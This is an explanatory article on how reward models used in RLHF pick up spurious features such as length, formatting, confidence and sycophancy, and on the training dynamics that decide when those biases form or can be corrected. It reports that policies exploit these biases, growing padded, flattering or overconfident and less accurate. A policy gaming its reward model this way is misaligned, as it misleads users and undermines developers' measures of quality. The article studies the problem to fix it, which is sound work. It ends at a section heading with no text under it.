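# When reward models acquire spurious features during training, and when they can be corrected

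## Reward models, spurious features and how reliance is measured

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single numerical score for how good the response is. Language model developers use this score in place of human judgment, which is too expensive to collect for every response a model produces during training. Training a language model with a reward model in this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it shaped much of the behavior of assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

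Many reward models are known to give higher scores to answers that are longer, more heavily formatted, more confident or more flattering, even when the extra length or flattery adds nothing. Training a language model on such scores pushes it toward padded and flattering answers. The remedy depends on when and how this bias arises, which is less clear. The bias could come from the language model used to build the reward model, form in the first steps of training on preferences, or be a lasting property of the preference data that no amount of training removes.

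### From language model to reward model

Developers build a reward model from a base model, a language model that has already been pretrained and usually instruction-tuned. They replace its final layer, which converts the network's internal activations into next-token probabilities, with a linear head. The head is a vector of weights $w$ that multiplies the final activation vector $h$ to give a single score, $r = w \cdot h$. Everything below the head carries over from the base model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives this as the standard recipe.

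Next comes a set of preference pairs. Each pair has one prompt and two responses, and a human annotator or another model has labelled one response chosen and the other rejected. Training rests on a statistical model of comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In it, the probability that the chosen response wins depends only on the margin $m$, the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one:

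$$P(\text{chosen wins}) = \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

The loss for the pair is $-\log \sigma(m)$. If the network scores the chosen response 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5, the margin is 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Adding ten to both scores doesn't change the margin, so the loss stays the same.

The slope of the loss has size $1-\sigma(m)$, so this pair acts on the weights with strength 0.27. At a margin of 4 the strength would be about 0.02, so pairs the network already ranks correctly by a wide margin have almost no further influence. The loss doesn't depend on why a response was chosen, so the network can lower it by using any property of the text that separates chosen from rejected responses.

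Developers then apply the finished reward model to another language model, the policy. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts the policy to raise its average reward minus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for drifting from the starting policy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) bases its analysis on the closed-form ideal solution, in which each response's original probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. If one response scores higher than another by $\delta$, its odds against the other grow by a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$, so when $\beta$ is small, even a slight error in the reward causes a large error in the policy.

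### Core and spurious features

A core feature is a property, such as factual accuracy, that makes a response better by the standard the labels are meant to reflect. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data without making the response better.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a reward model built on Llama 3 8B. The model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct one-sentence account of Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the correct answer has a 46 percent chance of beating the longer wrong one. At $\beta = 0.1$, an ideally optimised policy would multiply the odds of the longer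 wrong answer against the correct one by six.

A spurious feature helps a reward model on aligned pairs, where it points to the chosen response, and hurts it on conflict pairs, where it points to the rejected one. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) counted both kinds in 2,500 examples from Skywork, a collection of preference data used to train many open reward models. In pairs where only one response used list-style structure, that response was the chosen one 65.5 percent of the time. Most of these pairs are therefore aligned, so a reward model lowers its loss by rewarding lists.

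That count does not make structure spurious, because the lists may really have been clearer. The problem is harder for length, because a longer answer often says more. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate the effects of length and content, using GPT-4 as the judge rather than a trained reward model. They split the quality of an answer into desirability (correctness, consistency and absence of toxicity), which does not depend on length, and information mass, the amount of information in the text, which usually grows with length. When they tripled an answer's length by pasting it three times over, which added no information, it lost to the original more often than it won. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. Length therefore affected GPT-4's preferences mostly through the information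 that longer answers contained.

This is good evidence that not every correlation with length is a mistake. It is weaker evidence that the judge was right, because the judge's own verdicts were used as the measure, and in one of the paper's examples GPT-4 chose the wordy answer where people chose the short one. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) sets what seems a sensible standard. A reward model need not be neutral about length, but with correctness held fixed, length alone should not decide whether a right answer beats a wrong one.

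Lamparth and colleagues formalize the same idea. They call a feature spurious if the expected true reward no longer depends on it once the prompt and all the other listed features are known. This definition depends on the list of features, the distribution of responses, and the true reward, which nobody observes. Preference data alone therefore cannot show which features are spurious. That requires an outside standard, such as a checked answer to a math problem.

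### Decoding, reliance and exploitation

The claim that a reward model "has a length bias" can mean three different things, and people often treat evidence for one as proof of another.

A feature is decodable when its value can be read from the network's activations. Fein and colleagues use a probe, a direction $p$ computed as the difference between the average final activations for verbose and concise answers. Such a direction can exist without affecting the score $w \cdot h$, where $w$ is the head's weights and $h$ is the final activation. If $p$ is orthogonal to $w$, moving $h$ along $p$ leaves the score unchanged. Any competent language model encodes roughly how long a text is, so a reward model built from one probably does too, whether or not it rewards length.

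A reward model's reliance on a feature is how much its score changes when the feature changes and the rest of the response stays fixed. A single direction decoded from the model's activations may fail to capture this reliance. When Fein and colleagues removed such directions, length and position biases shrank, but sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of merit) largely remained.

Exploitation is a property of the policy, and *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured it by sorting a policy's answers into length bins 20 tokens wide, before and after reinforcement learning, and calculating how much of the rise in reward occurred within bins. On WebGPT, a set of long-form questions, the reward rose by 0.82, but only 2 percent of that gain came from better-scoring answers of the same length, and the rest came from longer answers. On technical questions from Stack Exchange,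 the within-length share was 53 percent. That reward model's scores also correlated with length, but the starting policy's answers were already close to the length limit, so the policy had little room to increase its reward by writing more.

A policy can also change which features it exploits while the reward model stays the same. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy against a fixed Skywork reward model, with and without a penalty on the number of tokens. Without the penalty, the policy's expressed confidence stayed at its starting level. With it, answers became shorter, as intended, but the policy also grew overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Any reward the model gave for confident wording was already there, and the policy began to exploit it once the penalty removed the advantage of longer answers.

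### Correlations and counterfactual edits

The simplest measure of reliance is the correlation between reward and a feature over some set of responses. Singhal and colleagues computed it among eight answers to the same prompt, so that prompts which call for long answers could not produce the correlation. But the answers still differ in other ways that can produce one. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) point out that if the negative reviews in a test set also contain more typos, a reward model that penalizes typos will appear to penalize negative sentiment, even if sentiment has no effect on its scores.

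Regression partly separates the contributions of different features. Lamparth and colleagues define linear reliance as the coefficients of the best linear approximation to the reward using several features at once, so length, formatting and confidence each have their own coefficient. Features left out of the regression can still distort these coefficients. The coefficients also depend on the responses used to compute them, so they may change as reinforcement learning moves the policy toward different responses.

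Counterfactual edits come closer to the definition of reliance. They change one attribute of a response and leave the rest alone, so that the scores before and after can be compared. In practice a language model does the rewriting, and it also changes other things. GPT-4o, for instance, nearly always fixes typos, whatever the instruction. *RATE* corrects for this by rewriting twice. To measure the effect of sentiment on a negative review, Reber and colleagues have the model make the review positive, then turn the positive version back to negative, and they compare the scores of the two rewrites, leaving out the original. Both rewrites have had their typos fixed, so the effect of that change cancels. This assumes that the side effects do not vary with the direction of the rewrite and that they add to the reward without interacting with the attribute under study.

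Bharadwaj and colleagues applied this procedure to length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Because the edits alone provide no outside standard, they also collected three human judgments for each of 100 pairs per feature and took the majority. They report a skew rate, the share of pairs in which the model favors the edited version, and a miscalibration rate, the share in which the model and the human majority disagree. Both rates are needed to distinguish a bias from a preference that people share. Models favored the structured version 89.5 percent of the time, but people liked it too, so structure had the lowest miscalibration rate of the five features among reward models, about 15 percent. For jargon and vagueness, reward models disagreed with people in more than half the pairs.

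### Conflict pairs and RM-Bench

A third approach uses pairs of responses in which the correct one is known and the spurious feature favors the wrong one, and measures how often the reward model still ranks them correctly. It requires neither edited copies of a response nor human votes on style. RM-Bench is the usual benchmark of this kind, covering chat, code, math and safety. Earlier benchmarks often paired a strong model's answer with a weak model's, so a reward model could succeed by recognizing the strong model's style. For RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write both responses, except on harmful prompts. On those, which make up about a fifth of the benchmark, the correct response is a refusal and an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful alternative. For chat, they induced GPT-4o to insert factual errors, which human annotators checked. For math and code, they sampled repeatedly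 and kept one right and one wrong solution, using reference answers and unit tests to tell them apart.

Each response then comes in three styles. The original is detailed and uses Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. GPT-4o removes the formatting to produce a detailed plain-text version, then summarizes the plain-text version to produce a concise one. In the chat domain, correct responses average 40 tokens in the concise style, 351 in detailed plain text and 423 with Markdown. Pairing each style of the correct response with each style of the incorrect one gives nine pairs.

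| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Chosen: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Chosen: detailed, Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In the Easy split, the better response also has the richer style (aligned pairs). In the Normal split, the two responses have matching styles. In the Hard split, the worse response has the richer style (conflict pairs). A scorer unaffected by style would be equally accurate on all three splits. A scorer that relied only on style would get 100 percent on Easy, 50 percent on Normal by guessing, and zero on Hard.

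One model in the original evaluation, BTRM_Qwen2_7b, scored 90.7 percent on Easy, 69.7 on Normal and 34.5 on Hard. The Normal score shows that it detects correctness to some degree. Insensitivity to content alone would leave the Hard score near 50 percent, so style must be overriding what the model detects. For a rough estimate of the effect's size, suppose that margins on matched pairs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one, and that a richer style shifts the margin by a fixed amount. An accuracy of 69.7 percent then corresponds to an average advantage of 0.52 for the correct answer, while the Easy and Hard scores imply style shifts of 0.81 and 0.91, both over one and a half times as large as that advantage.

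Its average over the three splits was 64.9 percent. The chat model SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct averaged 64.8, with 57.5 on Easy, 67.6 on Normal and 69.4 on Hard. The two models look equal on their averages, though SOLAR, if anything, gives richer style lower scores.

Some of the Hard deficit may not reflect style bias, because GPT-4o wrote the concise versions as summaries and may have cut useful working from correct solutions. The gap is still too wide and too common to dismiss. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a new reward model from Gemma 2 9B on the Skywork data, and it scored 87.6 on Easy, 70.6 on Normal and 42.4 on Hard. There is also some evidence that Hard accuracy predicts style bias in policies. Liu and colleagues found that higher Hard accuracy on chat was associated with less style bias in the policies trained on the reward models, though they examined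 only four.

### When reliance could arise or be corrected

A reward model's reliance on a spurious feature could start as early as its base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma rank words such as "freedom" and "love" differently even when trained on the same preference data with the same procedure, and that the base models' own word probabilities already show the difference. These are preferences among values, so the finding makes it plausible, but does not show, that reward models also inherit a preference for length or lists. If reliance does start in the base model, a developer could choose a different base model or alter the existing one before preference training.

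In the first steps of preference training, margins tend to be small, so aligned and conflict pairs affect the weights with roughly equal strength, and the more common type determines the direction of the updates. Lists are on the chosen side in 65.5 percent of the pairs that differ in structure, so the net effect is to push the model toward rewarding lists. Correcting this early effect requires a change to the data or the training method that is in place from the start.

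Later in training, aligned pairs have wide margins and have lost most of their influence, while conflict pairs now have the larger losses. The network might then learn the core feature and stop relying on the cue, or it might keep relying on the cue and memorize the exceptions. A developer who intervenes mid-run has to guess which of these is happening.

Wang and colleagues use a first training run to correct a second. They train a reward model to the end, estimate how each training pair affects its losses on the Easy, Normal and Hard splits, reweight the pairs accordingly and train again from the base model. Fein and colleagues intervene at the last opportunity, after training has fixed the weights, by subtracting the probe direction from the activations each time the reward model scores a response.

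## Why gradient descent learns some features before others

The timing of a correction to a reward model matters largely because gradient descent learns predictive features at different speeds. This can happen even in a network too simple for practical use, and a short calculation gives the order in which that network learns its features.

### A two-layer linear network

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) studies a network that multiplies its input by one matrix of weights and then multiplies the result by a second. The network has no nonlinear step between the two, so it can compute only what a single matrix could. It learns differently, though, because the gradient for each layer depends on the weights in the other.

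The analysis assumes whitened inputs, which have equal variance in every direction. The relation between inputs and targets then splits into independent modes, each pairing a pattern in the inputs with the pattern it predicts in the targets. A mode's strength $s$ is how strongly its two patterns correlate.

Treat one mode as a feature. Let $w_1$ be its weight from the input to the hidden layer and $w_2$ its weight from the hidden layer to the output. The network's response to the feature is the product $u = w_1 w_2$, and the squared error is lowest when $u = s$. With small steps, gradient descent follows

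$$\tau \frac{dw_1}{dt} = w_2(s-u), \qquad \tau \frac{dw_2}{dt} = w_1(s-u)$$

where $\tau$ is the inverse of the learning rate. Each weight moves in proportion to the remaining error and to the other weight. If the two weights start out equal, they stay equal, so $w_1^2 = w_2^2 = u$, and the product rule gives

$$\tau \frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-u)$$

This equation produces an S-shaped curve. At the start $u$ is tiny, so learning barely moves even though the error is at its largest. Growth then feeds on itself, roughly exponentially at rate $2s/\tau$. It is fastest at $u = s/2$ and slows to nothing as $u$ approaches $s$. Separating the variables and integrating from a starting value $u_0$ gives the time to reach any level $u$:

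$$t = \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\frac{u(s-u_0)}{u_0(s-u)}$$

Setting $u = s/2$ gives the time to half-learning:

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\frac{s-u_0}{u_0}$$

With $u_0 = 0.001$, a feature of strength 1 is half learned after $3.45\tau$, and a feature of strength 0.25 after $11.03\tau$. At $5.75\tau$ the network has learned 99 percent of the strong feature and less than 7 percent of the weak one. If training stopped then, the network would rely almost entirely on the strong feature, even though the data support both.

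The network learns features in this order because it has two layers. In a single-layer network with the same inputs, the equation is $\tau\, du/dt = s-u$, and every feature reaches half its final value at $0.69\tau$, whatever its strength.

The starting value matters less than the strength, because learning time depends on it only logarithmically, but a large enough starting value can reverse the order. If the weak feature began at $u_0 = 0.1$ instead of 0.001, it would be half-learned at $0.81\tau$, well before the strong one. A pretrained network could plausibly start with some features already partly learned.

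Saxe and colleagues also simulated a nonlinear network with tanh activations on a set of 32 input patterns. Its learning curves stayed close to the formula, although they warn that this probably depends on the problem. A more important limit for reward models is that they have one output, which gives them only one mode when the inputs are whitened. All the predictive features would blend into that mode and grow together. Length and correctness could then develop at different speeds only if something else differed between them, such as how strongly each one shows up in the network's internal activations.

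### What "simple" can mean

Researchers often call results of this kind a simplicity bias, meaning that networks learn simple features first. They have used "simple" in at least four senses and measured each on different models.

One meaning is low frequency. A low-frequency function changes slowly as its input changes, and spectral bias is the tendency to learn such functions first. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network fitted the slow waves first, even when the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest. Strength of correlation alone would predict the opposite order, because the fastest waves were then the largest parts of the target. For functions of one variable, *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for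 Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) derived a learning time that grows with the square of the frequency.

Those networks were small and trained on artificial targets, but *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) found the same bias in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Frequency there means how quickly the classifier's output changes from one image to another, not how much fine detail an image contains. The strength of the bias also varies with network design. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), a physics paper, reports a stronger bias with smooth activation functions such as GELU than with the piecewise-linear ReLU.

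For text, the nearest equivalent of frequency is sensitivity, which is how easily the output changes when a small part of the input does. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) lists several studies in which transformers favored low-sensitivity functions, and one in which BERT-like models learned simple functions first. Length is a low-sensitivity feature because changing one word hardly affects it. Correctness can be highly sensitive. In the Schrödinger's cat example from RM-Bench, replacing one word made a right answer wrong, but the reward fell by only 0.01.

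"Simple" can also refer to the statistics of the data. A network might first separate classes by their averages, then by how pairs of input values vary together, and only later by relations among many values at once. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, called this the distributional simplicity bias. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and trained identical copies on imitations of the photographs. The crudest imitation kept only the average image of each class and the covariances between its pixels. The copy trained on it did as well on real photographs as the original for about 50 steps. Copies trained on two imitations that were more realistic, made with generative models, matched the original for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

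Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) ran the test in the other direction in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*. They trained networks on real images and tested them on images from one class that had been edited to match the averages and covariances of another. After about 1,000 steps, ConvNeXt networks assigned over 40 percent of the edited images to the second class, compared with 10 percent by chance. By the end of training, the networks had mostly stopped doing this.

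The same paper proves that the low-order statistics of text are the frequencies of single tokens, then of token pairs, and so on. Belrose and colleagues tested checkpoints of Pythia, a family of language models, on artificial text that matched only the single-token or only the token-pair frequencies of the training data. The models' loss on both kinds of text fell to a first low between steps 64 and 256, sooner for the single-token text. It then rose until about step 1,000 and later fell below the first low. Belrose and colleagues think that by then the models could infer the artificial text's statistics from context. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) has since reported that image generators also learn simple statistics before complex ones.

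Length and list markers are close to single-token statistics, because counting tokens or bullet symbols is enough to detect them. Whether a proof holds depends on the relationships among many tokens. The Pythia results don't establish that reward models learn length first, because Pythia started from random weights, whereas a reward model starts from a network that has already learned far more than token counts. The best evidence that the order can reappear after pretraining comes from images. Refinetti and colleagues repeated their experiment with a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The network learned faster, but it learned the statistics in the same order.

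"Simple" can also be defined relative to the network. The neural tangent kernel, $K(x,x') = \nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x')$, measures how much a small training step on one example changes the network's output on another. Here $f$ is the network's output, and the gradients are with respect to its weights. The kernel's eigenfunctions split the learning problem into separate directions. In a very wide network the kernel hardly changes during training, so with squared error the error along each eigenfunction shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the eigenfunction's eigenvalue. Features that line up with large-eigenvalue eigenfunctions are easy for the network to extract, which makes them highly available.

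Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, used this decomposition to explain spectral bias, showing that low-frequency functions are easier to learn when inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. Real data are rarely spread so evenly. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyzed a linear network on clustered data and found that clusters with more examples produce larger eigenvalues. A cue therefore becomes more available simply because most examples share it.

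They then studied image networks trained on biased datasets such as Waterbirds, in which 95 percent of the waterbirds appear against water and 95 percent of the landbirds against land. In a small convolutional network, the features with the largest eigenvalues responded to the background rather than the bird. In experiments that included a ResNet-18, Lim and colleagues scored features separately for availability and for how well they predicted the label. The shortcuts were more available but less predictive. The same combination would be a concern in a reward model, where formatting may be easy to extract but only loosely related to quality.

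Finally, "simple" can mean that a rule has a short description. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses this meaning to predict how the amount of training data affects what a network learns.

These meanings often apply to the same features, but not always. For example, whether an answer contains an even number of words is short to describe but extremely sensitive, because adding any single word changes the result. Refinetti and colleagues give a case in which the function stays equally simple while the statistics it fits become more complex. They trained a single artificial neuron, whose decision boundary is a straight line throughout training. The line first turned to fit the class averages, then the covariances, then higher-order statistics.

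Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Position*, a call for more research on training dynamics. Spectral bias concerns the function the network computes, and distributional simplicity bias concerns the data, so neither is a broader version of the other. They raise the possibility that both reflect a simpler bias toward patterns that occur often, which would fit the result on clusters.

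### When a spurious feature has the head start

Kernel strength is the easiest of the four meanings to combine with the correlations in a dataset. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) derives a condition under which a network initially learns a spurious feature faster than the core one.

Give each example a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$. The core feature always equals $y$. The spurious feature $z$ is also $+1$ or $-1$, and equals $y$ on a share $a$ of the examples. Suppose separate weights handle the two features, so that their kernels add up:

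$$K = \beta_c\, y y' + \beta_s\, z z'$$

Here $\beta_c$ and $\beta_s$ are the strengths of the core and spurious features. Before training, the network favors neither label on average, so every example pulls on the output with the same force, one half. Every pull on the core feature goes in the right direction, and its response grows at rate $\beta_c/2$. For the spurious feature, the share $a$ pulls one way and the share $1-a$ pulls the other way, which leaves $2a-1$. Its response grows at rate $\beta_s(2a-1)/2$. The spurious feature is therefore ahead at the start if

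$$\beta_s(2a-1) > \beta_c$$

On conflict examples, the two responses oppose each other, and the margin changes at rate $\frac{1}{2}[\beta_c - \beta_s(2a-1)]$. When the condition holds, this rate is negative, so the network gets worse on conflict examples before it can improve. Fazla and Hashemi illustrate the effect with a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. On landbirds photographed over land, the part of the output due to the background settled much sooner than the part due to the bird.

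The same algebra works for preference pairs if the label records which of the two responses the annotator chose. In common preference datasets, annotators chose the longer response in about 56 to 63 percent of pairs, so $2a-1$ lies between 0.12 and 0.26. Length would need to be between 3.8 and 8.3 times as strong as a core feature that always agreed with the label to be learned first.

Preference labels are noisy, however, and no core feature predicts them perfectly. If the core feature agrees with the label on a share $c$ of pairs, some of its pulls cancel too, and the condition becomes $\beta_s(2a-1) > \beta_c(2c-1)$. The length figures need no adjustment because they already count agreement with the noisy labels. The table gives the value of $\beta_s/\beta_c$ above which the spurious feature leads. It illustrates the formula with invented values for the core feature and does not report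 measurements of any reward model.

| Spurious feature agrees with the label | Core feature agrees 100% | Core feature agrees 75% | Core feature agrees 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% (length, low end) | 8.3 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 63% (length, high end) | 3.8 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 65.5% (lists in Skywork) | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.97 |
| 95% (Waterbirds backgrounds) | 1.1 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

The last row shows why conclusions from image benchmarks may not apply to reward models. A Waterbirds background needs to be only slightly stronger than the bird to be learned first, so a network that learns backgrounds first is weak evidence about whether a reward model would learn length first. Label noise closes much of the gap. In the right-hand column, lists would be learned first even if they were slightly weaker than the core feature.

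Length's kernel strength could be four or eight times that of correctness. For a linear head on fixed activations, a feature's kernel strength is the square of the distance by which it shifts the activations. Length would therefore have to shift them only two to three times as far as correctness does, which seems possible for a property as visible as length. Fazla and Hashemi leave both strengths as unknowns, so applying the condition to an actual reward model would require measuring them first.

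The condition describes only the first moments of training, when all examples still have equal weight in the gradient. A feature's raw agreement with the label therefore counts in full, including any part that exists only because better answers tend to be longer. The simple version gives each feature the same strength in every example. In a more general version, Fazla and Hashemi let the strengths vary, and some conflict examples improve from the first step while others get worse. In preference data, the pairs most likely to get worse would be those where a much longer answer contains a subtle error.

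### How the amount of data changes the order

The condition contains no term for the size of the dataset. In practice size matters, and Marty and colleagues explain why by treating learning as compression. Imagine having to send someone the labels of a dataset in as few bits as possible. You first send a model, at a cost of $L$ bits, and then whatever the model gets wrong, at an average cost of $D$ bits per example. For $N$ examples the total is

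$$L + N \cdot D$$

A model that uses a simple spurious feature has a small $L$ and a large $D$. A model that uses a complex core feature has a large $L$ and a small $D$. With little data the spurious model is the cheaper one. The core model becomes cheaper when $N$ exceeds

$$N^* = \frac{L_{\text{core}} - L_{\text{spurious}}}{D_{\text{spurious}} - D_{\text{core}}}$$

Suppose, for example, that length predicts 60 percent of preference labels and correctness predicts 75 percent. By the standard entropy formula, encoding each label takes 0.97 bits using length and 0.81 bits using correctness. If describing correctness took 8,000 more bits than describing length (an arbitrary figure), the switch to correctness would come at about 50,000 pairs, when the savings of 0.16 bits per pair add up to the extra 8,000 bits. The switch comes earlier if the spurious feature is weaker or the core feature is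 more informative.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, with networks trained from random weights to tell small digits from large ones. The digit's color and a watermark along one edge, taken from a bank of arbitrary patterns, also correlated with the label. They trained networks on datasets of different sizes and measured how much the networks relied on each feature by shuffling that feature across the test images. The networks relied on color when trained on little data and switched to the digit's shape when trained on more. Across all settings tested, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

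The watermark experiments give reason to doubt that more data will solve the problem. The watermarks predicted the label better than the digit did, but using them meant memorizing many patterns, which required a long description. Networks trained on a moderate amount of data used the digit, while those trained on a lot of data used the watermarks instead. Preference data could contain similar cues, such as the phrasing habits of a particular language model whose answers usually win.

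The correlation of 0.976 is impressive, but the theory does not explain why color is easier to learn than shape. It takes this as given, because Marty and colleagues estimate $L$ from how quickly a network learns a feature when they shuffle everything else. The theory's candidate models also each rely on one kind of feature, whereas the trained networks moved gradually from one kind to another and mixed them along the way. $N$ is the number of examples in the dataset, not the number of training steps, so the result does not imply that training longer on the same pairs would cause the switch.

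Marty and colleagues also suggest that pretraining makes complex features easier to learn, because the network has already learned much of what it needs to describe them. If so, a reward model might switch to relying on correctness with far fewer pairs than a network trained from scratch. But pretraining would presumably make the complex spurious cues easier to learn too.

### How the optimizer changes the order

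The explanation so far of why models learn strong features first assumes plain gradient descent. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) shows that this order can disappear under Muon, an optimizer that has become popular for training language models because it is fast. Muon makes the nonzero singular values of each weight matrix's update approximately equal, so a weak direction gets about as large a step as a strong one.

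In the two-layer linear network, a simplified version of Muon makes $w_1$ and $w_2$ grow at the same constant speed for every feature. Their product therefore grows with the square of time and reaches the feature's strength $s$ after a time proportional to $\sqrt{s}$, so weaker features are learned first. A feature of strength 0.25 takes half as long to learn as one of strength 1. Under gradient descent, in the example above, the weaker feature took more than three times as long as the stronger one to be half-learned.

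Whether this helps depends on which feature is stronger. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) studied image data in which the spurious feature, such as the color of a digit, was the stronger one. Muon learned the core features faster and did better on the worst-performing group of examples, while stochastic gradient descent (SGD) relied on the spurious features. The optimizers Shampoo and Adam (the usual default) also learned the core features much better than SGD did. All four optimizers had about the same average test accuracy, so an ordinary test set would not have shown the difference.

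Dragutinović and colleagues got the opposite result by making the spurious feature weaker. They added one pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, in a position that revealed the label, and then tested the networks on digits without the pixel. When the pixel was faint, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon, which had begun to use the pixel earlier. As they made the pixel brighter, Muon came to reach the higher peak. The two papers are consistent because learning all features at once helps when the spurious feature would otherwise be learned first, but hurts when it would otherwise be learned late.

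This makes it hard to predict which optimizer will suit a reward model. If length is the stronger feature, switching from SGD to Muon should help the model learn correctness sooner. If length is the weaker feature, which is possible given the 56 to 63 percent agreement, the same switch could make the model rely on length earlier. Neither paper tested a reward model.

Adam behaved like Muon in both comparisons, so networks trained with Adam probably don't learn features in as strict an order as the linear network does. Some order remains, though. Belrose and colleagues trained their ConvNeXt networks with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and still found that the networks used averages and covariances early in training and more complex statistics later.

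The optimizer also affects how long a network's initial weights matter. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 from random weights of different sizes. With SGD at a low learning rate, final test accuracy varied by 26.5 percentage points depending on the initial size, even though every network fitted its training data almost perfectly. Training for 5,000 epochs left the gap nearly unchanged. With Adam, AdamW and Muon, the gap was between 4 and 5 points, and well-tuned SGD with a higher learning rate, momentum and weight decay removed it. However, Das and colleagues varied only the size of random weights. A base model's weights also carry learned features, which an optimizer may not erase as easily.

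## What happens to the slower feature once the easy one is learned

A network that learns to reward length before correctness may still learn correctness later, depending on how much training signal is left once length predicts many of the labels.

### How a learned cue changes the gradient

When training begins, the margin $m$ is close to 0 for every pair, so the factor $\sigma(-m)$ that scales each pair's gradient is about 0.50. Suppose the reward model then learns to reward lists, so that aligned pairs reach a margin of 3 and conflict pairs fall to −3. The factor drops to 0.047 for aligned pairs and rises to 0.953 for conflict pairs, about 20 times as large.

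In many aligned pairs the chosen response is also more accurate, but these pairs have a strength of 0.047, so the model learns very little about accuracy from them. Most of what it still learns about accuracy has to come from conflict pairs.

A cue can push margins this far only if it predicts the label well. Say it agrees with the label on a share $a$ of pairs, and the model uses nothing else. Aligned pairs then strengthen the model's reliance on the cue with total force $a\,\sigma(-m)$, and conflict pairs weaken it with total force $(1-a)\,\sigma(m)$. The two cancel at

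$$m^* = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

Once the model has learned the easy feature, each aligned pair has strength $1-a$ and each conflict pair has strength $a$. The average over all pairs is $2a(1-a)$, compared with one half at the start. The gradient for a core feature that is equally present in both kinds of pair therefore shrinks to $4a(1-a)$ times its original size. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) derives this result.

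| Cue agrees with the label | Margin $m^*$ from the cue alone | Core feature's gradient, as a share of its original size |
|---|---|---|
| 63% (length, high end) | 0.53 | 93% |
| 65.5% (lists in Skywork) | 0.64 | 90% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 36% |
| 95% (Waterbirds backgrounds) | 2.94 | 19% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 4% |

The cues in preference data slow the learning of a core feature only slightly. Lists would reduce its gradient by about a tenth, while a Waterbirds background would reduce it by four-fifths. Several weak cues together can predict a label better than any one of them, so the real reduction in a reward model is probably larger than the table's figures, though still likely to be well below that in the usual image benchmarks.

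The size of an update depends on the distance between the final activations of the two responses as well as on the margin. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) points out that the gradient for the head's weights has size $\sigma(-m)$ multiplied by this distance. Among pairs with nearly the same margin, gradients still grew with the distance. On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the smallest gradients, since a right and a wrong solution may differ in a single step.

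This works against the core feature, because standard training gives some of its weakest updates to pairs of answers that match in style and differ only in correctness. Those pairs are the best possible evidence in a dataset that correctness matters. When Xie and colleagues rescaled each pair's loss to offset the distance between its two answers, performance on RewardBench's reasoning category improved by over 5 percent.

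### Mislabelled pairs and memorization

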